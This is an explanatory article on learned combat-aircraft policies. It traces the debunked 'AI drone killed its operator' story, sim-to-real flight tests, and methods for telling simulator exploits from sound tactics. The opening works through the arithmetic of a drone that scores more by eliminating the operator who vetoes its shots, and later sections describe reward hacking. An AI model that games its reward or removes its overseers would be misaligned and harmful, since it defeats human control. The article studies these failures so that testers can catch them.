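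For example, suppose the drone can't tell good targets from bad ones, and its estimate for each missile site is a 70% chance of earning 10 points and a 30% chance of losing 20 if it destroys the site. If it fires at every site, it averages 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point per site. If an operator stops the bad shots, it averages 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. Over ten sites, the drone averages 10 points without the operator and 70 with, as before, so the operator is worth 60 points to it.

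On balance, the outcome is plausible for a drone set up this way but unlikely to arise by accident. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, for example, nobody supervised the policies during a fight, so they had no refusals to avoid. The set-up is most likely in a simulation built to study this problem. The BBC reported suggestions on social media that any real experiment would have been a planned scenario of that sort, with no machine learning during the task. Building the ten-site mission and training a policy in it would be a modest project, and it would show what the arithmetic can't, which is whether the policy first learns to kill the operator, destroy the tower or fire quickly to avoid a refusal.

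Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that had helped revise Directive 3000.09, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment showed the department taking safety seriously by thinking through hypothetical problems early. But Hamilton had said the thought experiment came from outside the military, so it is weak evidence of what the department was doing.

### The story after the correction

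Most of the original articles now include the correction, but some of their headlines don't reflect it. Max Hauptman's article for the military news site Task & Purpose, *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, carries a note that the site updated it on 2 June 2023. The text explains that the Air Force denied everything, but the headline still attributes the story to the Air Force. Defence Connect's Australian report, *Skynet goes rogue*, reported an attack on the operator. The society's own write-up also survives in its uncorrected form in a copy saved on Readwise, a service for storing articles.

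Videos repeating the story spread further than the corrections. On 2 June, the day of the correction, an Instagram account posted a clip in which the YouTube commentator Philip DeFranco told the story as fact. Three days later, Loreben Tuquero of the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim false in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation…* (2023) and traced it to the society's page. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the retractions had come quickly and helped a little, but that the damage was done. People who already distrusted the military's use of AI decided that it could have happened anyway.

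Later versions mostly included the denial, some earlier than others. Later in 2023, in an investigation for The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, Stratton and Kehrt told the whole story as an account of a simulation, then reported that it was only a thought exercise, and then that Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. A reader who stopped after two paragraphs would have believed the simulation took place. SPYSCAPE's *WarGPT*, an undated article on military AI, put the disclaimer first. Hamilton kept a public role after the episode. In *AI-enabled Valkyrie drone teases future of US Air Force fleet* (Demarest, 2024), he imagines a pilot flying with several drones that carry out missions of their own.

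Few dated retellings of the story appear after 2023, and as of 2026 the correction is still the fullest public account of the story's origin. Writers on AI safety can illustrate reward hacking without causing the same confusion. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) uses the example of a system that must reduce the enemy's presence by reducing the sound of gunfire, and so attacks building sites and firework displays. The example is at least as far-fetched as Hamilton's, but it is labelled "Scenario", which makes clear that it is hypothetical.

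### The tank detector that learned the weather

Military AI already had a cautionary tale of doubtful origin. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to recognise tanks hidden among trees. It sorted the photographs almost perfectly but failed on new ones. The network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the pictures with tanks were taken in one kind of weather and those without tanks in another.

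Writers have repeated the story for decades without agreeing on the details. The tanks appeared on a sunny day in the version the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told in the early 1990s, but on cloudy days in the one the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky told in 2008. Neither cited a published experiment. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen, who collected many versions, concluded that it probably never happened.

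The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a possible origin of the tank story. Around 1960, he attended a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks in pictures, and he suggested that it might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If his memory is right, later tellers turned his objection into a discovery. Hamilton's story also changed from a possibility into a reported event, but Hamilton made the change himself and corrected it within ten days.

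Researchers have since properly documented the kind of failure described in the tank story. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had also learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others, so this helped the networks predict pneumonia without relying on signs of it in the lungs. No published military simulation has yet shown behaviour like that of Hamilton's drone. The nearest published case is the Army's artificial commander, which would sacrifice its own units for a higher score.

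## What happens when these policies fly real aircraft?

Learned policies have flown full-size fighter aircraft since December 2022. None of the programmes has reported a policy that won in simulation and then failed outright in the air, though engineers have reported smaller differences from simulation and fixed some of them between flights. This is good evidence that the policies can fly but weaker evidence that they can fight, because in nearly every flight software still decided whether a shot hit, and in many it also simulated the enemy.

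### The simulator on board

Most of the American flights used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its flight controls can imitate other aircraft, and an AI agent can send them commands. A safety pilot on board can switch the agent off. Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, said in a DARPA video, "We have taken the entire simulator laboratory and crammed it into an F ..." TWZ (formerly The War Zone) covered the video in *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024).

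An exploit learned in simulation can still work in a real aircraft. When the X-62A fights a computer-generated enemy, software determines where the enemy is and whether a shot has hit. That software may have the same artifacts as the simulator in which the policy trained.

Suppose a policy learns to dodge missiles in a simulator where, because of a programming error, a missile loses track of any aircraft that dives steeply. The policy dives every time and survives 90 attacks in 100. Engineers load it onto a real aircraft and attack it with simulated missiles that run on the same software. The real aircraft responds a little more slowly, so it survives 88. A real missile would keep tracking, and the aircraft would survive only 40. The sim-to-real gap then has two parts:

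J_sim − J_real = (J_sim − J_flight) + (J_flight − J_real)

50 = 2 + 48

J_flight is the policy's score when a real aircraft fights simulated missiles. The engineers can measure only the change in score from full simulation to J_flight. They would correctly report that the policy lost 2 points in the move to a real aircraft, but they would not detect the simulator error that produced most of its score.

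### DARPA's dogfights

The first flights took place between 1 and 16 December 2022, when, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AI agents piloted the X-62A on 12 test flights. Some of the agents came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that had also run the AlphaDogfight Trials, and fought dogfights against computer-generated opponents. Others came from one of the laboratory's own programmes and fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range. Although the opponents were simulated, the agents were flying a real aircraft and had to stay within real airspace boundaries.

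EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each supplied agents for DARPA's ACE programme. DARPA had planned to try the agents on smaller aircraft first but skipped that phase, saving a year or more. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team met no major problems but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he didn't describe.

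*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. According to TWZ, engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. The line count is a poor measure of the sim-to-real gap because it doesn't separate repairs from planned improvements, but it does show that the agents at the end of the programme differed from those that first came out of the simulator. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the teams also used the flight data to correct their models of the aircraft.

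The choice of aircraft may also have helped. Unlike an ordinary fighter or drone, the X-62A can imitate the handling of other aircraft, so engineers can to some extent make it fly more like the simulated aircraft.

In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and then flew nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 ft of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their combined speed, they would have covered the distance in 1.1 seconds. Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. A speaker in the DARPA video said the agents did not break the training rules, which set safety limits for practice fights. Warrior Maven points out that the 2020 agents had never trained on those rules.

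The human opponent added realism by making choices that no programmer wrote, in an aircraft with real limits. But he couldn't hide from the agent. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent on the X-62A receives all the data it needs directly from its adversary and doesn't have to sense anything. Search adds that the adversary's state may take fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* also reports that the two aircraft exchanged data throughout the dogfights.

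An Air Force spokesman gave a different account, in which human operators locked onto the targets while the AI flew. Both accounts could be true of different flights. In either case the agent didn't have to find its enemy, so it still had some of the idealized sensing that helped the AlphaDogfight policies. Nobody fired at the crewed F-16, so software also had to judge whether gun shots would have hit. The Air Force's announcement doesn't include the score.

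### An agent that closed too fast

Shield AI, which in 2021 bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, has publicly described one difference between simulation and flight in some detail. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, Chris Graham, its lead machine-learning engineer, writes that test pilots on early flights found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to the distance to the enemy. Engineers added the limit to training, and Graham reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

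An example shows the reason for such a rule. Shield AI's agents had to stay at least 1,000 ft from other aircraft. An attacker that starts 1,500 ft behind its target and flies 200 knots faster reaches that limit in 1.5 seconds and must then break away. If it flies only 50 knots faster, it has about 6 seconds to aim.

Graham doesn't say how the simulator scored the gun, so it is unclear whether the fast approach was an exploit. Three explanations fit. The simulator may have given the agent steadier aim at high closing speeds than a real aircraft allows, which would be a physics shortcut. It may have penalised danger too lightly, which would be an engagement-rule gap or a badly chosen reward, depending on what the designers meant to penalise. Or the approach may have worked, and the pilots just found it alarming. The reported gain in precision counts against the last explanation, because limiting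 speed would not have improved aim that was already steady.

The repair doesn't show whether the simulator was at fault, because the engineers added the pilots' rule to training and didn't report what, if anything, was wrong with the simulator. Testing the old agent in a corrected simulator would have shown this. Adding the rule was surely the better use of time for a company that wanted a safer agent within days.

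The 1,000 ft limit, one of the safety rules that made the flights possible, also ruled out most of the head-on attack that won the AlphaDogfight Trials. In the earlier example of two aircraft closing at 800 knots, an attacker that must pass at least 1,000 ft from its opponent has to begin its turn about 3,500 ft away, outside the AlphaDogfight gun's 3,000 ft range. The ACE flights therefore provide little evidence about whether that tactic would work in combat.

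Before letting an agent fly, Shield AI expected it to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the fights it began on the attack and to be killed in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. Exploiting the simulated gun would make these targets easier to meet. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder, told TWZ in 2024 that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of its engagements. That is one loss in a thousand fights, and 21 flights could not include anywhere near that many, so nearly all the evidence for the rate must come from simulation.

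### Dodging a missile that wasn't there

In 2025, graduating students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train agents that evade missiles. Lockheed Martin announced the project in February 2026.

According to Aerospace America, which interviewed participants, Lockheed Martin first built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulators with randomly varied settings. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, said the hope was that reality would fall within those variations. The best agents then progressed through low-, medium- and high-fidelity simulators. In the high-fidelity simulator, the students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they were about to experience. At least five agents went on to half a dozen flights in the autumn.

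The crew took off by hand, then for each trial chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and handed over control. The agent reacted to a simulated missile until it dodged the missile, was hit, or exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points, or planned trials, which would be around 17 per flight.

Most of the flying looked familiar to Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project. The aircraft would roll upside down and pull, or weave. But Wang recalled an agent that turned left in a way no pilot would choose. A pilot banks left and pulls, which presses the crew into their seats. The agent banked right and pushed the nose away, so the aircraft swung left with the crew's heads on the outside of the turn. The crew floated out of their seats through a wide turn that ended in a dive.

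An F-16 can pull about 9 g but push only about 3, so a pushed turn is much wider than a pulled one can be. Pushing could still have made sense. If the aircraft was already banked to the right, pushing would have started the left turn without taking time to roll left first, and the dive may have been the real aim. It's also possible that nothing in training discouraged the manoeuvre, because a simulator has no crew who could become ill. Or the simulated missile may have performed poorly against a target that pushed, in which case the turn exploited a weakness in the simulation.

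The flight showed that an F-16 can perform the turn, which rules out one kind of physics shortcut. It couldn't show that a real missile would have missed, because the missile was still simulated and flying a real F-16 wouldn't correct any flaws in the missile model.

The people involved in the tests described them cautiously. Wang, Wu and Matthew Beard, a Lockheed Martin manager, told Aerospace America that the aim was to learn whether the training method could transfer an agent from simulation to real flight, and that some of the missiles were impossible to evade anyway. All three thought the method had worked. OJ Sanchez, who then ran Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division, went further, saying in Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* that the aircraft had responded appropriately "to keep the pilot alive", although the warning and the missile were both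 simulated.

Lockheed Martin also reports "robust sim-to-real transfer" and says its engineers could recreate in simulation what the agents had done in the air. This is a demanding test of how accurately the simulator models the aircraft's movements, but it barely tests the missile model, because the missile was also simulated during the real flights.

### Real targets and real sensors

In April 2026 the X-62A flew using data from its own sensor. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a test programme called HAVE HEAT, in which an agent used live data from Lockheed Martin's Legion pod, an infrared sensor that finds aircraft by their heat, to steer the X-62A to intercept a T-38 jet trainer. The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

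This test went further than the earlier dogfights. Kohler, the spokesman who also gave the account of human operators locking on, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*) that this time the AI locked onto the target itself. An infrared sensor measures direction well but distance poorly, and Search notes that it can lose a target that stands out too little against the sky. A policy that had learned to rely on exact positions would probably have done badly.

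It is unclear how much of the difficulty reached the policy. The pod's data are classified, and its software may have turned the raw data into a clean track before the agent received it. Lockheed Martin doesn't give the number of attempts. Even if all 27 succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. The agent's task ended when it reached a position from which it could attack, and neither the company nor the Air Force describes any simulated shots or a T-38 that tried to escape.

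Alongside HAVE HEAT, the school tested another supplier's agent and stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within their users' limits. The next step is to install a radar. Kohler expects that and some limited flights by the end of 2026, with fuller tests from early 2027.

A year earlier, a European programme had combined a real opponent with real sensors. Helsing, a German defence company, trained an agent called Centaur by self-play, and the Swedish manufacturer Saab installed it in a Gripen E fighter. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur gathers decades of simulated combat experience in as little as 24 hours, and that the project took less than six months from conception to flight. Sweden's defence procurement agency funded the project.

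Saab and Helsing report three flights over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* says the first two took place "via a simulator", but Saab (2025) describes all three as flights. In the first two, a real aircraft may have flown against simulated opponents. In the third, Centaur faced a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range and tracked it using sensor data. Centaur manoeuvred the Gripen E and told its pilot when to fire.

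Saab's team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some runs switched off command-and-control data, the information that reaches a fighter from outside. These were good choices because they would have caused trouble for an agent that had memorised one opening or relied on information it might not have in war. But Saab and Helsing published no results from the individual runs, and Helsing's statement that Centaur already has "human-level capabilities" for controlling aircraft on complex missions is the developer's own judgement.

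Simulated weapons matter more in beyond-visual-range combat than in a dogfight, because the aircraft may never come near each other and the outcome depends almost entirely on how far a missile can reach and how well it follows a turning target. Neither company describes a missile launch. If a Gripen turns away just as a simulated missile runs out of energy, the turn is real, but whether it would have saved the aircraft from a real missile depends on how accurate the missile model is.

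### A small drone over the Netherlands

The most detailed public account of a learned policy in flight concerns a much smaller aircraft. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a 2.9 kg propeller drone built to chase and hit other drones, such as the Shahed type that Russia and Iran have used. A detection program draws a box around the target in images from a nose camera. A filter uses the box to estimate the target's position and speed, and the policy sends commands directly to the throttle and control surfaces.

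The simulator counted a hit and ended the episode when the drones came within 3 m of each other. Nothing after that point could affect the reward, so training never taught the policy what to do next. In real flight, the drone flew through its target, the target left the camera's view, and the drone turned back hard to find it again. This hardly matters for a weapon, which would have exploded, but a sudden violent turn is dangerous during a test with another aircraft close by.

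Timing also caused problems. In training, the policy received data 40 to 50 times a second, but on early flights the drone's software supplied it only 10 to 20 times a second. At 30 m/s, a typical speed for this drone, it travels 3 m in a tenth of a second, which is the full radius of a hit. The researchers list matching the two rates among their key insights. They also had to remove the engagement's elapsed time from the policy's inputs. That number stayed small in training, but in flight the program ran continuously while a pilot switched its control of the drone on and off, so the number grew far beyond the values in training and made the policy unpredictable.

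The team made the tests more realistic in stages to find out whether failures came from flight control or perception. The first target existed only in software, at fixed coordinates, and the computer drew it onto the camera image. The team then made this target move, and finally used a real drone whose operator tried to dodge.

| Target | Attempts | Counted as interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, stationary | 6 | 5 |
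| Simulated, moving at 8 m/s | 8 | 4 |
| Real drone, evading | 6 | 3 |

Four successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 22% to 78%. The standard for success was also looser with a real target, because the pilots took over at the last moment to avoid a collision. In the simulator, a drone that got no closer than 6 m would not have counted as a success. Estimates from the video put the three successful approaches at about 3, 6 and 8 m, though the last two probably came closer after the measured frames. The target's flight log failed 17 seconds after launch, so nobody can check the actual distances.

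In one failure with the real target, the detection program picked out something else in the sky, a bird or another aircraft, and the drone pursued it. The flying was not at fault. The researchers had simulated noisy bounding boxes, delays and periods when the drone lost sight of the target, but never a false target. Their human operators also mistook the object on the screen for the target.

After the flights, the team found a serious bug in the simulator. It had mixed up two ways of measuring acceleration, which added a force that opposed every turn and made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy did slightly worse once the team fixed the bug, probably because it had adjusted its steering to the extra force. It still intercepted real targets. This kind of error is harmless because it made the task harder.

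The flight tests had not revealed the bug. A successful flight shows that a policy can tolerate its simulator's errors, but not that the simulator is accurate. That tolerance probably came partly from training that varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30%.

The policy also swung the rudder from side to side, both in simulation and in the air, making the drone yaw visibly even in level flight. Nobody has explained why. The swings were larger when the policy estimated that the target was farther away. The researchers suspected that the movement helped it judge distance, but the swings persisted when they gave it a perfect camera. They also considered whether the swings widened the view or acted as a brake, but found no support for either. The bug seemed an unlikely cause too. When they replaced the policy's rudder control with a simple conventional controller, the interception rate in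 simulation hardly changed. Strange behaviour can therefore carry over to a real aircraft without being an exploit or being useful.

### Which parts were real

| Flights | Enemy | How the agent knew about the enemy | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| X-62A dogfights, from September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Data from the F-16, or a human lock-on | Simulated |
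| Have Remy, 2025 | Simulated missile | Simulated warning | Simulated |
| Gripen E, third flight, 2025 | Crewed Gripen D | Aircraft's sensors | No launch described |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | Crewed T-38 | Infrared pod | None described |
| Dutch interceptor, last stage, 2026 | Remotely piloted drone | Camera | Pilots broke off before contact |

Every test in the table used a real aircraft, so an agent that relied on impossible turns or instant engine response would have had trouble each time. Real opponents and real sensors appeared in some of the later tests. A real weapon did not decide the outcome of any test.

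A military missile model probably avoids the crudest errors of the AlphaDogfight gun's cone, because engineers can build it from the missile's known physics and check it against live firings. But live firings are few, and the targets mostly fly as people expect targets to fly. A policy that pushes into an outside turn takes the missile model into conditions where it may never have been checked against a live firing.

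No one can fire live missiles at a crewed X-62A to test a learned policy. As long as people are on board, some of the combat must be simulated, and safety rules will still exclude tactics that might work in war. Drones loosen both limits. The Dutch team built its interceptor and target from the same type of inexpensive model aircraft, so a collision would have cost little more than the two airframes.

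## How can testers tell an exploit from a real discovery?

The most direct test for an exploit is to remove the simulator artifact behind it, because the exploit's advantage disappears without that artifact. For example, testers can't fire live missiles at a crewed aircraft to check whether a learned dodge works, but they can change the simulated missile and rerun the fight.

The test has two steps. In the *swap*, engineers replace the suspect part of the simulator with a more accurate one and rerun the policy *frozen*, meaning without further training. In the *retraining*, they train a new policy in the corrected simulator and check whether it learns the same tactic. If it does, the tactic didn't depend on the artifact; otherwise, it probably did.

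### Why the swap alone misleads

A frozen policy can fail in a corrected simulator even if its tactic is sound. Engineers may still be tempted to stop after swapping simulators, because the swap is quick and retraining can take days.

Suppose an unmanned jet has learned to dodge missiles by climbing towards them and rolling away at the last moment. In simulation, this works 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the turn that human pilots would make. The engineers notice that the simulated missile is too slow, so they replace it with a better model that reaches the jet several seconds sooner. Without retraining, the jet now dodges the missile 45% of the time.

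The climb may have worked only because a slow missile couldn't follow the aircraft upwards. Or it may work against a fast missile too, but the policy starts it too late because it learned its timing against the slow one. Retraining the policy against the fast missile shows which explanation is right.

| What is true of the climb | Original simulator | After the swap | After retraining | Fights in which the retrained policy climbs |
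|---|---|---|---|---|
| It needed the slow missile | 80% | 45% | 52% | 2% |
| It works, but must start earlier | 80% | 45% | 76% | 90% |
| It needed the slow missile, but another good tactic exists | 80% | 45% | 74% | 3% |

All three cases look the same after the swap. In the last row, the retrained policy wins nearly as often as before but no longer climbs, so the climb was an exploit. Testers must record the tactic as well as the win rate, because the win rate alone would not reveal this.

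Timing problems of this size are realistic. *BVR Sim*, the open simulator for air combat beyond visual range, includes a comparison in which only the missile's steering method changed. Fired from 16 nautical miles at an F-16 flying straight, the missile with simple steering hit after 36 seconds. With a more elaborate method, in which the missile first climbs and then adjusts its steering in stages, it hit after 28 seconds, at Mach 1.71 instead of 1.35. This was a single simulated shot, but a policy that had learned to begin its escape 30 seconds after launch would have been too late against the second missile.

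Swapping in a more realistic model can also make an exploit look sound. Suppose engineers replace a simulated laser-like gun with one whose bullets take time to arrive, and the frozen policy still wins 80% of its fights. Its opponent trained against the old gun, so it never learned to dodge bullets. Once the opponent retrains, the policy's win rate might drop to 55%. Both sides therefore need to retrain.

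### What retraining can miss

A useful tactic may, by chance, not reappear after retraining. Suppose the climb is useful but training discovers it in only 30% of runs. A single retraining run would then miss it 70% of the time, and the testers would wrongly call it an exploit. If they retrained ten times, the chance of missing it every time would be about 3% (0.7¹⁰).

Starting training from the old policy instead of a random one makes the tactic easier to find again, but the new policy may then keep climbing only because the old one did. Engineers can test the tactic more directly by making one policy climb in every fight, letting it learn only when to start, and comparing it with the best policy that never climbs. If the climbing policy does better in the corrected simulator, the tactic is useful there, whether or not ordinary training finds it.

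A tactic that reappears after engineers replace part of the simulator has passed the test only for that part. The climb might not depend on the missile's speed but still depend on an unrealistically good warning sensor. The replacement is also a model and may have its own errors. Engineers also need a better model to make the swap, which is a serious obstacle for enemy weapons they have never tested.

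### How much one part can matter

Swapping aircraft to test a policy can badly mislead testers, as the cross-aircraft experiment in *BVR Sim* shows. A policy trained only on a simulated F-16 was tested in four unfamiliar aircraft. It won 45.5% of the time on average when the low-level controller, which carries out the policy's commands, matched each aircraft, but only 13.2% when the controller kept its F-16 settings. Win rates varied widely between aircraft.

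| Aircraft | Win rate with matching controller | Win rate with F-16 controller |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |

The policy flew 960 fights in each case. In the F-16, the two controllers had the same settings, so the 0.3-point difference is only chance. In the F-22, the policy won more often than in the aircraft it had trained on, but it won no fights when the researchers gave the F-22 the wrong controller settings.

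The policy's tactical choices were good enough to win four fights in five, but one unsuitable component had hidden this. A tester who saw only the zero win rate might conclude that the policy had exploited the simulated F-16 and learned nothing useful. Training on all five aircraft helped only partly. With the F-16's settings used throughout, a policy trained on all five won an average of 29.4% of its fights across them, compared with 21.2% for the policy trained only on the F-16, but it still won just 0.3% in the F-22 and 0.8% in the F/A-18.

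None of these policies was a suspected exploit, and every fight took place in one simulator. The researchers recovered only the totals, so nobody can check whether the F-22 crashed, missed its chances to shoot or flew into missiles. In a real investigation, those details would help testers distinguish a control problem, such as a jet that can't hold its altitude, from a possible bad tactic in a jet that flies well but still loses.

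### What the other methods catch

The two-step test needs a suspect. Other methods help testers find one, though each misses some kinds of artifact.

Testers can start by **reviewing replays**. Goecks and colleagues, who caught their simulated tanks crossing impassable terrain, call visualization tools essential for discovering unintended behaviour. They add that they need better ones to understand a learned commander's plans in detail. An expert will quickly notice an impossible movement, but may miss a policy that reacts to an enemy it shouldn't be able to see. Experts can also mistake a good idea for an error, as the Go players did with AlphaGo's 37th move. They also have time to watch only some of the replays. If an exploit decides one fight in a hundred, a reviewer who watches 50 random replays has about a 60% chance of missing it. It helps to watch the most lopsided wins first.

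**Running the policy in a second simulator** can reveal an artifact that nobody suspects, as long as the two simulators don't share it. BVR Gym, Light Aircraft Game and *BVR Sim* are separate open simulators, but all three calculate flight with JSBSim, which the AlphaDogfight Trials also used, so a policy that relied on an error in JSBSim could keep its advantage in all of them. B-ACE, another open simulator, has its own flight model and would be a better check.

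A small calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a tactic is an exploit, and that a sound tactic would still work in the second simulator 90% of the time. If the second simulator has a 60% chance of sharing the artifact, a pass lowers the probability of an exploit only to 40%:

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

If the chance of sharing the artifact is 10%, a pass lowers it to 10%.

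A failure in the second simulator is harder to interpret, because that simulator may be the less accurate one, or it may send the policy data in a different format or at a different rate. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) identifies transferring agents from the software they learned in to military simulators as a challenge in itself, and calls for common standards.

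Testers can change one simulator parameter at a time and rerun the policy, for example with the missile's drag 10% higher and then, with drag restored, with its sensor delay 10% longer. If the win rate collapses after one small change, the policy may be exploiting an error in that parameter, but a sound tactic can also depend on precise timing. The method also misses combinations. Suppose a policy wins if the missile either turns too slowly or has too slow a sensor, and the simulator has both faults. The policy will still win if testers correct only one of them. With ten parameters at five values each, changing them one at a time takes 41 settings, while trying every combination takes almost ten million. Neither approach can test the effect of a feature the simulator omits, such as wind, because there is no parameter for it.

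**Searching for inputs that break the policy** uses a second program to look for starting positions, sensor errors or enemy moves that make the policy lose. In 2022, for example, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, by steering it into positions it misjudged. But an exploit makes a policy win, so a search for losses will tend to avoid the situations where the exploit works. The search can still provide a clue if the losses begin suddenly at a threshold set in the simulator's code, such as the 500 ft distance at which the AlphaDogfight gun stopped working.

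**Comparing flight data with the simulator's prediction** tests the simulator directly. Engineers feed the commands recorded on a real flight into the simulator and measure how far the simulated aircraft's path differs from the real one's. As with Have Remy's outside turn, this checks the model of the aircraft but not the model of a simulated missile.

The flight records also cover only conditions that someone has flown, so it helps to compare them with the conditions the policy flies in. Suppose a policy spends 40% of its fight time below 100 m, but only 1% of the recorded flying took place there. A close match between the simulator and the records would mostly show that the simulator is accurate above 100 m, so the engineers should make real flights below that height before they trust the policy's score.

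### Using learned agents to find bugs

Learning agents are good at finding bugs because of the same persistence that makes exploits a problem. Goecks and colleagues concluded from their work with simulated tanks that reinforcement learning "can be a tool to detect and strengthen simulators". Engineers can train an agent, look for wins that seem too easy, repair the simulator and train again.

Software can detect some exploits automatically. With its engine idle and no wind, an aircraft can trade speed for height, but its total energy can't increase. If an agent's aircraft starts a glide at 3,000 m and 200 m/s and later reaches 3,100 m at the same speed, the simulator has wrongly added energy equal to 100 m of height. A program can check for this in every fight, even when the flying looks ordinary. Similar checks can catch ammunition that never runs out or a vehicle inside a wall.

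An agent finds only bugs that help it earn reward. The Army's commander earned points for crossing the riverbed, so it benefited from tanks that could cross anywhere. A commander trained to stay on one bank might never have found the flaw. Testers who use agents to find bugs therefore need varied missions and rewards, including some that no real force would want. Even after ten agents in a row have found nothing, the simulator may still have bugs that would not have increased any of their rewards.

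DARPA has funded similar work through Gamebreaker, a programme started in May 2020 and run by Javorsek, who also ran the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) describes the aim as measuring how balanced a game is, finding the settings that most affect its balance, and exploring the tactics and rule changes that upset it most. A game is unbalanced if one of two equally skilled players wins much more often because of how the game is built. Commercial developers want balance because it makes games more enjoyable, but DARPA pointed out that military strategists want imbalance.

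Nine teams in DARPA's Gamebreaker program received $1 million each for 18 months, according to Defense Daily (2020). They included Heron Systems and EpiSci, which also built dogfighting agents for DARPA. Most teams used commercial or open-source games such as StarCraft II, but BAE Systems also worked on a wargame from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Northrop Grumman used Command: Modern Operations, a detailed combat simulator sold to the public (Breaking Defense, 2020). A Northrop representative said that using AI "to exploit engagement models" could improve military strategy (ASDNews, *NOC Awarded DARPA Gamebreaker Contract*, 2020).

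That sentence assumes the engagement models are right. In StarCraft, an overpowered unit really is overpowered, because the game has no outside reality to match. In a military wargame, a search for imbalance could flag a weapon because it would dominate a real war or because someone mistyped its range, and the result would look the same either way. Gamebreaker's method could produce a list of candidates for the two-step test. DARPA planned final demonstrations for August and September 2021 but does not appear to have published the results, so it is unclear whether any team found errors in a military simulator.

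DOT&E's *COMBAT* (2023) outlines a later DARPA programme that applied machine learning to the enemy side of Army wargames. Human teams usually play the enemy and rely on long-established tactics. A machine-learned enemy might surprise the Army's players in useful ways, or it might teach them to defend against attacks that only work in the wargame.

### What official rules require

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose latest public version took effect on 25 January 2023. An autonomous weapon must be shown to perform reliably and effectively "under realistic conditions", and it must work as expected against enemies who adapt. Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour.

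An exploit is behaviour of that kind, so a strict reader could argue that the directive already obliges testers to look for exploits. But its wording is general. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI, and a programme could plausibly satisfy the provisions above without replacing any part of a simulator or retraining anything. The Pentagon issued more detailed manuals in December 2024 on the operational testing of AI-enabled systems and the *validation* of simulations, which means checking that a simulation is accurate enough for its intended use. An explicit duty to search for exploits would fit better in manuals like those, or in a weapon's own test plan, than in a policy directive.

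On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026.

The order could make testing either stricter or looser. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing, evaluating, verifying and validating high-security AI systems, which could include checks for simulator exploits. A week after the signing, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary in a letter about a revision that speeds up fielding and compresses testing. A compressed schedule might still leave time for the swap, but repeated retraining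 would be easy to cut because it takes longer, even though it answers the more important question.

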